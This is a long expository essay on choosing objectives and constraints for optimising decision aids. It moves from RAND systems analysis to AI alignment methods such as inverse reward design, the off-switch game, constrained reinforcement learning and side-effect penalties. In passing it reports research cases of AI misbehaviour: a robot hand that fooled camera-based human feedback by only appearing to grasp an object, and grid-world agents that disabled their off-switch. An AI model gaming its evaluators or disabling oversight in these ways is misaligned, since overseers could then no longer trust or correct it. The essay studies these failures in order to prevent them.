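$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{C} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}},$$

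which rises as spending falls, and the best force is the smallest one that money can buy. R-173 escaped this in its first ratio because it fixed the cost in advance, so that maximising the ratio there meant maximising damage. The ratios for losses had no such anchor. A force that lost almost nothing would score superbly on both of them, however little damage it did.

McKean's general advice was to maximise gains minus costs. This requires a common unit. A business can use money, but an air force mostly cannot, because nobody knows how many dollars to subtract for a lost crew. *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955) describes the usual wartime solution. An analyst choosing a bomber formation could fix the losses and maximise the destruction, or fix the destruction and minimise the losses. Both methods gave the same formation for the same scale of attack.

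Decision-makers had distrusted ratios long before RAND. *A History of Cost-Effectiveness* (Quade, 1971) describes a War Department board that had to choose in 1886 between two types of twelve-inch coastal gun. Steel delivered 0.8 times as much muzzle energy per dollar as a new cast-iron design. The board asked for a further analysis, which gave the same result, but it still recommended steel for reasons that muzzle energy per dollar did not measure. It had no evidence that cast-iron guns would last, leading European nations had tried cast iron and rejected it, and buying cast-iron guns would hold back the American steel industry.

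Edward Quade, who had been Paxson's assistant, recalls that he didn't know economics was relevant to weapons until RAND's economists "tore my first system study apart". In 1971 he reported that practitioners largely understood the pitfalls of ratios and had mostly stopped using them. This is good evidence for the first view, because analysts had made a class of mistake, worked out why it was a mistake, and taught one another to avoid it.

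### Asking what the objective is for

Hitch wrote in 1955 that after eight years of work on criteria at RAND, he and his colleagues had found rules about which criteria to avoid, but few generally useful rules for choosing good ones. The best positive advice was to ask what a proposed objective was for and to check it against that higher-level purpose.

Hitch gave an example from air defence. Certain fighters carried enough armament for a 50% chance of shooting down a bomber they had intercepted. Experienced officers were pleased with this, since nothing in the Second World War had come close. But the defence would have to stop one massive atomic attack, or at most a few, and nearly all its cost lay in getting a fighter into position to fire. Even lavish armament cost almost nothing by comparison. Adding more would increase the number of bombers the defence could shoot down by nearly half,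 while the extra weight would reduce the fighters' performance by around 5%. Hitch thought some of the officers had realised, without even a rough written calculation, that they were economising on the cheapest part of the system, but the doctrine changed only after RAND presented its analysis.

The most admired study of this kind began with a dull question about where to build overseas bases for American bombers, and Albert Wohlstetter nearly turned it down. He then realised that the bases would become targets as Soviet forces grew, so the site with the best terrain and climate might be the worst place to leave a bomber. He and three colleagues compared four ways of basing the whole force, scoring each on the cost of reaching targets and the losses on the way and on the ground. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only to refuel. According to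 Watts, Quade credited the study with making the force more secure and saving a billion dollars in planned construction.

Quade (1981), in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, gives a method for doing this. The analyst starts with a tentative objective, finds out which plans it would favour, and shows the client what those plans would lead to. The client may then realise he wanted something else. For example, an official who asks where to put a new medical centre may really want a healthier district, which several small clinics or a screening programme might serve better. Quade thinks an analyst should be glad when a client begins with vague aims, because precise ones are rarely well thought through at that stage. He considers finding the right objective more important than finding the very best plan, because a wrong objective wastes the whole study, while a slightly inferior plan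 does little harm.

People can revise an objective only if they can find out that it is wrong. Watts points out that wartime analysts soon learned from the war itself whether, for instance, convoys should be large or small. RAND, by contrast, was advising on aircraft that the Air Force would have to keep for ten or fifteen years, for a kind of war that nobody had fought. Paxson's critics could find the flaw in his criterion because they knew a great deal about bombers and could read his assumptions. When a plan is hard to understand and its results come late or cannot be undone, someone must get the objective nearly right the first time, and by Hitch's own account nobody had a theory of how to do that.

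### Treating the stated objective as a clue

Hitch's analyst finds out what the client wants by asking and arguing. Computer scientists have since tried to make the system do part of this work. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues start by observing that designers choose an objective with certain situations in mind, and that it usually works in those. The objective is therefore good evidence of what the designers want in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

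Write $\hat r$ for the objective the designer states and $r^*$ for the true one. Let $V^*(\hat r)$ be how well the system would do, judged by $r^*$, if it pursued $\hat r$ in the situations the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers are more likely to state objectives that do well there:

$$P(\hat r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V^*(\hat r)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this round and gives a probability for each possible true objective:

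$$P(r^* \mid \hat r) \propto P(\hat r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*).$$

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and to keep to dirt paths rather than walk on grass. The designer tests the objective on maps with only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. If it takes the objective literally, it may walk straight across. A robot using the paper's method treats the designer's choice as no evidence about lava, because any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps. The true score could be anything, so a planner that guards against the bad possibilities goes round. In simulations, robots using the method entered the lava much less often than those that took the objective literally.

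Dantzig's bouillon cubes would be a natural case for this approach. He chose dry weight while thinking of ordinary meals, in which salt varies too little to matter, so his choice was not evidence that he would accept 200 cubes. A cautious program would have left them out even if no one had thought to set a limit.

However, it could do so only if salt appeared in its data, since a program cannot be uncertain about a quantity it does not represent. A cautious system can also reject good options, because a harmless new kind of paving is as unfamiliar to it as lava. If it avoids everything its designer never considered, it will miss the good plans nobody had thought of, which are a large part of the reason for searching. The method also assumes that designers choose the function with some care. If they take the first one they think of, as Hitch said they did, their choice reveals much less about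 what they want.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

Stuart Russell goes further in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. These machines start out uncertain about what those preferences are and use human behaviour as evidence about them. They never hold a final objective, and they treat anything people tell them as further evidence.

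The attraction is that a system of this kind has a reason to ask. Suppose a plan's true value to a user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, while doing nothing is worth 0. Carrying out the plan at once is worth 10 on average. If the system first puts the plan to the user, who accepts it when its value is positive and refuses it otherwise, there is a 60% chance of acceptance with an average value of 30, so the proposal is worth 18. In general, for a plan of uncertain value $U$,

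$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ \ge\ \max(E[U],\, 0),$$

so asking a person who judges correctly can never do worse on average than deciding alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), where the person's veto takes the form of switching a robot off.

Asking helps only because the system is uncertain whether the plan is good. If its estimates for the same plan ran from 5 to 15, asking would have no expected benefit, even if the estimates were wrong and the plan was a disaster. The user also has to be a decent judge. With the wider range, asking a user who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time is still worthwhile, with an average value of 12.8 compared with 10 for going ahead without asking. Once the error rate passes about 31%, the system does better on average by going ahead alone. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a system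 might not value learning in the way the proof requires, and that even one that does might not be sure to learn what people prefer.

The criterion problem therefore remains when the system is uncertain about its objective, because somebody must still decide which objectives it considers possible and what it counts as evidence for each. This is easier than writing down the right objective, since the list of candidates can be long and include some bad ones. But if the true objective is missing from the list, no amount of evidence will add it.

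### Learning the objective during use

A system can also keep collecting evidence while it works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. A program fitted a score to the answers, the robot trained on that score, and people compared new clips of its behaviour. After about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour, the robot learned to do a backflip without a hand-written objective, which would have been hard to produce.

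"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports what happened when people gave comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, a system trained on a score that no longer changed sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played the same rally over and over. The score had been fitted to early, clumsy play and became unreliable once the system played differently. Continued feedback corrected this, directly demonstrating that an objective needs revising in use.

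But people can only compare what they see. OpenAI, where several of these researchers worked, reported that a simulated robot hand trained this way to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. People's choices can also mislead when they see clearly, as Alice's choice of vegetables would. And if a decision aid's plans take years to play out, feedback during use may arrive no faster than it did for RAND.

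### Changing the proxy before it does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that any single proxy will be incomplete and suggest replacing it at intervals. They choose which features to include next by what they call sensitivity, the true value of slightly increasing a feature divided by the resources the increase uses. Moving resources from a feature with lower sensitivity to one with higher sensitivity improves the world, so the new proxy should include the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity.

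Neth's world of happiness and beauty shows the rule at work in its simplest form, with one feature counted at a time. The true objective is $x + y$ and the limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. One more unit of either feature has a true value of 1, and a slight rise in $x$ uses resources at the rate $2^x \ln 2$, so the sensitivities are

$$\frac{1}{2^x \ln 2} \ \text{ for happiness} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2^y \ln 2} \ \text{ for beauty.}$$

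If the system starts at (3, 3) with happiness as the proxy, it raises happiness to 3.58 before the budget runs out. The sensitivity of happiness is then 0.12 and the sensitivity of beauty is 0.18, so resources would do 50% more good if they went to beauty. With beauty as the new proxy, the system moves resources back until both features are at 3.32, where the sensitivities are equal and true value reaches its maximum of 6.64.

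The system has to stop there, but nothing in the new proxy makes it stop, and if left running it would push happiness down to zero. If the people in charge always switched proxies too late, the world would swing between all happiness and all beauty, and be equally bad at each end. So the rule works only if someone changes the proxy before the search pushes it to its limit.

Neth's more basic objection is that anyone able to apply the rule could have put beauty into the objective in the first place. Working out the sensitivity of beauty requires knowing how much beauty there is and what a little more would be worth, but beauty was left out of the proxy because nobody could measure it.

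This objection is strong against the rule as a calculation but weaker against the habit behind it. People can often tell that something has become scarce without being able to measure it. Members of a department, for example, can notice that their colleagues have stopped writing anything worth reading. That is enough to decide which way to revise the objective, but it gives little help in deciding when to stop. The safeguard is therefore the person's repeated judgement, and the measured proxy is a temporary convenience.

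### Goals suggested by a machine

Because choosing objectives is so difficult, an aid might help by proposing goals as well as plans, but the evidence on personal goals is discouraging. In an experiment with 259 participants, suggestions from an AI system made people's goals worse and reduced their motivation. How well a diet or a bomber works doesn't depend on who chose the objective, but a personal goal has to motivate the person who holds it. A system that scores goals by their content alone would therefore be using another incomplete proxy.

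The RAND economist Hitch argued in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960) that analysts must clarify and define objectives themselves and not expect some authority to supply them. But in 1955 he had conceded that there is often no single right criterion, because decision-makers differ in their ultimate values and in how they picture the future. In such cases, he wrote, the analyst can only report that one system is best for an air force with one task, and another system for an air force with a different task.

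## Second view: rule out kinds of recommendation

People who want different things from a plan can often agree on what they would refuse. Two air forces with different tasks may need different aircraft, but neither would buy one that poisons its crew. People who hold the second view would write such refusals down as constraints. Hitch distrusted constraints added to make up for a badly chosen objective, but some constraints instead rule out harms that are unacceptable no matter how far they would advance the goal.

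A weighted sum cannot rule out a kind of recommendation. Suppose an aid scores each plan as $G - wH$, where $G$ is progress towards the goal, $H$ is the harm and $w$ is a weight. A harmful plan scores higher than doing nothing whenever $G > wH$, and with an open-ended goal $G$ may have no upper limit. A larger weight only raises the amount of progress needed. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* gives cases where no amount of progress seems to justify the harm, such as breaching privacy to give a helpful answer or giving a false answer because it is reassuring. The constraint $H = 0$ rules out the harmful plan whatever the value of $G$.

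### A cap and its price

The simplest constraints are bounds, which keep a quantity above a minimum or below a maximum. Imagine a haulage firm whose program divides a driver's day between driving and work at the depot. An hour of driving earns the firm 3 and an hour at the depot earns 2. The working day is ten hours, and the firm allows at most six of them at the wheel, because tired drivers have accidents. With $x$ hours of driving and $y$ hours at the depot, the program has to

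$$\text{maximise } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 10, \quad x \le 6, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

Driving earns more, so the program assigns all six permitted hours to driving and the other four to the depot. This solution, $(6, 4)$, earns 26. Without the cap, the driver would drive for all ten hours and earn 30.

If the firm raised the cap to seven, the answer would be $(7, 3)$, which earns 27. The seventh hour of driving earns 3 but replaces a depot hour worth 2, so the firm gains 1. This gain is the shadow price of the cap, which is how much the best score would improve if the limit were one unit looser. The shadow price of the ten-hour day is 2, since an eleventh hour would go to the depot.

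A penalty of $w$ for every hour of driving could replace the cap. If $w$ is below 1, driving is still the better use of every hour, so the driver gets ten hours of driving. If $w$ is above 1, the driver gets none. If $w$ is exactly 1, every division of the day scores the same, so no value of $w$ makes the plan the firm wanted score higher than every other plan.

A penalty on only the hours beyond six works better. Any weight above 1 then gives $(6, 4)$, just as the cap does. Unlike the cap, which is a hard constraint, this penalty is a soft constraint, so a plan may exceed six hours if the gain outweighs the penalty. The two can therefore give different plans when circumstances change. Suppose the penalty is 2 per excess hour, and in the week before Christmas an hour of driving earns 6. Each excess hour now earns 4 more than an hour of depot work, which outweighs the penalty, so the program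 sends the driver out for all ten hours. The hard cap still limits driving to six hours, and its shadow price rises from 1 to 4.

As an economist might point out, the firm has still set a price, because in choosing six hours rather than five it accepted a little more danger for a little more money. A limit above zero nearly always involves such a choice. But the firm made the choice in advance and does not reconsider it when a week is profitable. The firm can also use the shadow price to see what the limit is costing, which helps it decide when to review the limit and predict where employees will be most tempted to get round it.

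### Limits need margins

The driver's plan sits exactly on both limits, as we would expect, because a linear program that has an optimal solution at all usually has one at a corner of the permitted region. The same is true of a small diet problem in the NEOS Guide, an online introduction to optimisation. It allows up to ten servings each of corn, milk and bread, and requires between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and at least 5,000 units of vitamin A. The cheapest diet has ten servings of milk, ten of bread and 1.94 of corn, and supplies exactly 2,000 calories. Allowing one more serving would save about 7 cents for milk or 11 cents for bread. These savings are shadow prices, which are reliable only for small changes in the limits. Raising both caps to eleven saves only 16 cents, less than the two savings combined, because the corn reaches zero before both extra servings are used.

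Capping one item also moves the search to another extreme, as when Dantzig capped the bran and got molasses. Plans at the limit are risky if the limit is slightly wrong. Human planners at the haulage firm might assign four hours of driving one day and five the next. The program will assign every driver six hours every day as long as driving pays better, so if the safe limit is five and a half, all its plans will be unsafe.

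Traffic makes matters worse. Suppose actual driving time varies around the planned time with a standard deviation of half an hour. A driver with a six-hour plan will then exceed six hours on half of all days. The firm can deal with this through a chance constraint, which limits the probability of breaking a limit:

$$P(\text{driving time} > 6) \le 0.05.$$

If the variation follows a normal distribution, the planned time must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, so it can be at most 5.18 hours. The new plan earns 25.18 instead of 26. The safety margin of 0.82 hours therefore reduces earnings by 0.82, or 1 per hour, which here equals the shadow price of the cap.

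A chance constraint treats a day of six hours and five minutes the same as a day of eleven hours. The search will use the whole 5% if that raises the score, and the constraint doesn't limit how bad those days are. The probabilities are also estimates, so the optimiser's curse applies to the risk as well as the score. A margin chosen for one plan in isolation is therefore too small for the plan that a long search selects.

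### Budgets for harm over time

Some aids recommend a whole sequence of actions, and the usual model for these is a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a budget $d_k$, and the problem is to

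$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for every cost } k,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_{C_k}$ the expected total of cost $k$, usually with later steps counting for less.

A limit on expected harm can be met on average even if some trips exceed it. Suppose a van can take a fast route past a school, which earns 10 and carries a 2% chance of an accident, or a slow route, which earns 6 and carries none. The firm limits the average chance of an accident to 1% per trip. The best policy is to toss a coin before each trip and take the fast route half the time. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that constrained problems can require random policies like this one, while ordinary problems never do. *A dynamical neural network approach for distributionally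 robust chance constrained Markov decision* (2023) writes the problem as a linear program in which the unknowns are how often the system takes each action in each state. The best policy is therefore again at a corner of the feasible set, and it uses the full accident limit whenever riskier actions earn more.

An average can also hide a disaster. One injury every year and a 1% yearly chance of a hundred injuries both come to one expected injury a year. For harms that nobody should trade, the constraint has to hold at every step, which *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

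$$h(x_{t+i}) \le 0 \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

where $x_{t+i}$ is the state $i$ steps from now and $h$ is positive in any forbidden state. A budget of zero has the same effect, as *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they never occur. The system then has to look ahead. A car two metres from a wall has not hit it, but at sixty miles an hour it has no safe action left.

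Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to get the same result from penalties. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When looking at the marker was the only requirement, the character met it at every weight. When they added the lava requirement, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and was good at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

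Their alternative lets the weights adjust during training:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \right).$$

The weight $\lambda_k$ rises while the policy is over budget $k$ and falls while it is under. In effect, training searches for the shadow prices by trial and error. The designer only has to set how often something may happen, such as contact with lava at most 1% of the time, which is easier to judge than a weight. But a weight rises only after the policy has exceeded its budget, so the method is better suited to training in a simulator than in a hospital.

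### Filter first, then optimise

A lexicographic order ranks plans by safety and uses the goal only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, remark that no utility function can represent such preferences, so a weighted sum cannot either.

Taken literally, the rule is useless to the haulage firm. Less driving is always a little safer, so the best plan would have no driving in it and earnings would never count. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* proposes a filter with thresholds instead. If the active constraints are those that apply in a context $c$, the admissible actions and the system's choice among them are

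$$A_{\text{adm}}(c) = \{a \in A(c) : C_j(a, c) = 1 \text{ for every active constraint } j\},$$

$$a^*(c) \in \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{adm}}(c)} U(a, c).$$

Here $A(c)$ is the set of available actions, $C_j$ equals 1 when an action meets constraint $j$, and $U$ scores everything that people are willing to trade off.

Which constraints apply depends on the context. Summarising a document is harmless if the user wrote it, but may breach someone's privacy if it contains another person's data. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* proves that if each of two actions has the same scores for helpfulness, risk and so on in both contexts, any weighted sum of those scores ranks the actions the same way in both, even when a constraint that applies in only one context requires the opposite ranking. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because the scores don't reflect whose document it is. Someone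 has to add that fact to the problem.

Designers also have to choose whether the task or the limit on side effects takes priority. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within a slack, an allowed loss of performance. If the haulage firm set a slack of 5%, the program could give up 1.5 of the 30 earned on the best day without a cap, and the driver would still be driving for eight and a half hours. Bajgar and Horenovsky, whom the paper also discusses, want the reverse order for capable systems, with a check for human rights violations that no other goal can overrule.

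Sometimes no plan passes the filter, as when a delivery needs seven hours of driving and the cap is six. Turning the cap into a penalty would let the program always return a plan, but it would also allow the long drives the cap was meant to rule out. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* instead includes asking, refusing, admitting uncertainty and passing the case to a person among the actions the system can choose. The program could ask whether the customer will accept delivery tomorrow, or refer the order to a manager. It should do the same if it cannot tell which constraints apply. For example, a system asked to write an email might draft it freely but ask for confirmation before sending it.

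This proposal has not yet been tested. If the constraints are too broad, the system refuses harmless requests and asks people too many questions. The step that decides which constraints apply can also fail on an unfamiliar case, and then even a perfect constraint has no effect. The proposal therefore includes measuring needless refusals as well as violations, since a system that refused everything would have no violations.

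### Penalising side effects

All these tools require somebody to name the harm beforehand, and whether anyone can complete such a list is doubtful. Some researchers have therefore looked for one general rule, which is roughly to do the task and otherwise leave things alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a hard constraint is too rigid for this. A robot crossing a room should not break a vase to save a few steps, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. They use a penalty instead, so that at each step the system receives

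$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ is a weight.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of options:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

$R(x; y)$ is 1 if the system is already in state $y$, decreases with the number of steps needed to reach $y$ from $x$, and is 0 if the system cannot reach $y$. The sum covers every state in $S$. Breaking a vase makes all states with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. A cruder measure that checks only whether the system can return to the baseline gives the maximum penalty in both cases. In one small grid test, a box blocked the way to the goal. Systems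 with no penalty or with the crude one pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. Systems using relative reachability took a slightly longer path and pushed it aside.

The system's behaviour then depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues first used the starting state, in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer. The system took the sushi off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. They also tried the state that would have come about if the system had never acted. In this test the belt carried a vase towards a fall, and the system earned a reward for rescuing it. The system collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the baseline. The third baseline was the state that would have come about if the system had skipped only its latest action, and using it removed both faults.

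Using "doing nothing" as the baseline has its own faults. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty by comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If an open door would let the wind knock over a vase, the robot is penalized when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it on the way out. For a decision aid, "doing nothing" could reasonably mean that the staff make their own plan. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's related idea of comparing a system's performance with that of a system that always leaves the decision to a human.

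Attainable utility preservation measures options differently. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the system a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most the system could still achieve on extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because a system that disables its own off-switch gains ability and becomes harder to correct.

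In five small grid worlds, the full method avoided every side effect. A system without a penalty trapped a crate, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. Relative reachability, with the never-acted baseline, failed on the off-switch and on a vase like the one above. Turner and colleagues expect that it would have passed with their baseline and a penalty on gains, so the test is stronger evidence for those two choices than for one measure of options over the other. Five random goals were enough for the full method to work, presumably because breaking things makes many goals harder at once.

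Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved the method to a game with billions of states, where a system builds or removes coloured cells and may wreck fragile green patterns that its reward ignores. They used a single extra goal and compared the result with the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
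|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Removing cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Building, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

With a plain penalty for any change from the starting state, the system did less damage than this in some of the static worlds, but where new cells kept appearing, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

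The weight is as hard to set as the baseline. In the small worlds, reaching the goal ended the game and removed all ability to pursue anything else, so reaching it was worth exactly $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1 the system never reached the goal, and in the crate world a very small $\lambda$ let the side effects return. In the larger game, a high weight stopped the system moving at all. Engineers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that one step may take it straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The haulage program makes this jump when the penalty on each hour of driving drops below 1, and the driver's daily driving time goes from zero to ten hours.

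Their example of a chemical plant raises a more basic difficulty. The plant's controller maximises production and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. No weight on the penalty solves this, because a high one shuts the plant and a lower one risks a toxic release. People have to specify which waste is bad, which means choosing part of an objective. A general penalty can reduce the number of harms they have to list, but they still have to judge which changes matter.

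### People the user left out

A cap on driving hours protects pedestrians as well as drivers, and the firm's earnings don't measure either group's interests. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark's recommendation system maximises engagement on a social network and increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, his objective was wrong by his own standards and he can revise it. If he doesn't mind, the system is already doing what he wants, so asking him more questions or learning his preferences more accurately would not help anyone else.

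Putting everyone's welfare into the objective requires a ranking of all the options on behalf of society. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under modest conditions, no way of combining individual rankings always avoids such inconsistencies unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit reply that people can agree on part of a ranking. They may all put A above B and above C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Rights work like this, since they secure certain things for everyone and leave the remaining choices open. This favours constraints over an objective that covers everyone's welfare, because constraints require agreement only on what is unacceptable. Larger groups agree on less, however, so the whole world would accept only a few constraints.

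A system also should not avoid every harm to outsiders. A company that improves its product takes customers from a rival, and most societies allow this. Korinek and Balwit would prohibit uses of AI that society finds too harmful at any level and tax uses that are acceptable in some amount, such as tracking individuals. The prohibition corresponds to a hard constraint and the tax to a penalty term in an objective function, except that a government can give the tax revenue to the people harmed, while a penalty term doesn't compensate anyone.

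A system might also spare outsiders without a rule. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests this by giving language models a task that never mentions harm to animals, but in which they must use fuel to avoid killing them. It measures the fuel because a model's answers to questions about animals don't establish how much it will give up to spare them. A model that uses the fuel has shown only that it will give up that much, and a user's open-ended goal may at some point require it to give up more to spare outsiders.

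Korinek and Balwit therefore want some rules to apply directly to AI systems, not only to the people who operate them. This helps when an operator ignores the rules or makes an honest mistake. It can also make breaches easier to find, since an inspector can check one lending algorithm for bias more easily than hundreds of loan officers. In a decision aid, it would also mean that users could relax constraints that protect only themselves, as Dantzig could by allowing himself a fourth bouillon cube, but not constraints that protect others. A haulage firm, for example, should not be able to switch off the limit that protects pedestrians.

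## Third view: settle for enough, or search less hard

A cap works only if somebody thinks of it. Dantzig thought of limiting salt only after his program had recommended 200 bouillon cubes, and even a general penalty on side effects requires someone to judge which effects matter. People who hold the third view would instead keep the aid from choosing the most extreme options. Even a careless cook wouldn't put 200 bouillon cubes in a day's meals. An aid that stopped at a good enough menu, or stayed close to the menus people actually eat, could have avoided the excess salt even if nobody had thought to limit it.

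### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon described the good-enough approach in 1955 and later called it satisficing. In his version, as *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) sets it out, a decision-maker chooses an aspiration level $k_i$ for each thing that matters and accepts any option whose values $v_i$ satisfy

$$v_i \ge k_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Simon argued that people and organisations look for an adequate option because they lack the information and computing power to find the best one. He was not thinking about safety. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies his idea to AI agents, which must also decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in making a decision. On the third view, a faster computer calls for more care about when to stop searching, because a longer search reaches more extreme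 options. If limited resources were the only reason to stop, a faster computer would be a reason to search for longer.

Operations researchers have a version of their own, goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed in the 1950s. Each goal has a target $t_i$, and the program minimises the amounts by which a plan misses its targets:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \left( u_i d_i^- + w_i d_i^+ \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) + d_i^- - d_i^+ = t_i, \quad d_i^-, d_i^+ \ge 0.$$

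Here $f_i(x)$ is what plan $x$ achieves on goal $i$, $d_i^-$ is the shortfall, $d_i^+$ is the excess, and $u_i$ and $w_i$ are their weights. A weight of zero means a miss in that direction doesn't matter.

Settling for enough works only if the targets can be met together. Suppose the haulage firm wants each driver's day to earn at least 24, with no more than five hours at the wheel. Four hours of driving and six at the depot earn exactly 24, and five of each earn 25. Both plans score zero, the best possible, so more driving cannot improve the score. If the firm raises the earnings target to 26, no plan meets both goals. A sixth hour of driving would remove the earnings shortfall but exceed the driving limit, so the choice depends on the weights, as it would in any weighted sum. With a target of 1,000 and a heavier weight on earnings than on driving time, the best-scoring plan is again ten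 hours of driving.

### Modest targets and strange plans

A target restricts only what it measures. If Dantzig had asked for at least two pounds of dry weight a day instead of as much as possible, 500 gallons of vinegar would still have qualified, given the error in the table. An upper limit on dry weight would have excluded that much vinegar, but two pounds of bouillon cubes would still have met the target exactly.

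The aid's choice among acceptable plans then depends on how it searches. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds, which may be an odd one if the search started among odd plans. The simplex method, applied to the haulage firm's goals, returns a plan at a corner of the acceptable region.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, raises another objection. A satisficing system might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a modest target. A decision aid could do something similar by recommending that users buy a more powerful optimiser and follow its plans.

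Dima and colleagues try to use the freedom that a modest target leaves. In their method the user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals on several measures, as in the example of the ten pieces of fruit, and the system keeps its expected totals inside that set at every step. With one measure it works roughly as follows. Suppose the aspiration is an expected total of ten deliveries. The system chooses an action freely, perhaps at random, and finds that whatever it does next, this action leads to at least 12. It then finds an action that leads to at most 7. Taking the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 gives

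$$0.6 \times 12 + 0.4 \times 7 = 10.$$

The free choice can serve safety. One criterion favours actions after which the system could not make the future very unpredictable, even if it malfunctioned or tried to. Another favours actions close to a default policy, for example one learned from people. A safety criterion is also a proxy, though, so Dima and colleagues advise against optimising it fully. They make each action $a$ less likely as its penalties $g_j(a)$ grow:

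$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Big),$$

where $\alpha_j$ weights each criterion and $\beta$ sets how strongly they count together.

The method guarantees the aspiration only in expectation, and only if the system's model of the world is right. In the example, there are never exactly ten deliveries in a day, so a user who needs ten every day would also have to ask for low variance.

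Dima and colleagues also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safeguard, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Whether this works depends on which actions the system chooses from. A random basket from Dantzig's 500 foods would rarely contain 200 bouillon cubes, but it would also rarely make a suitable dinner.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

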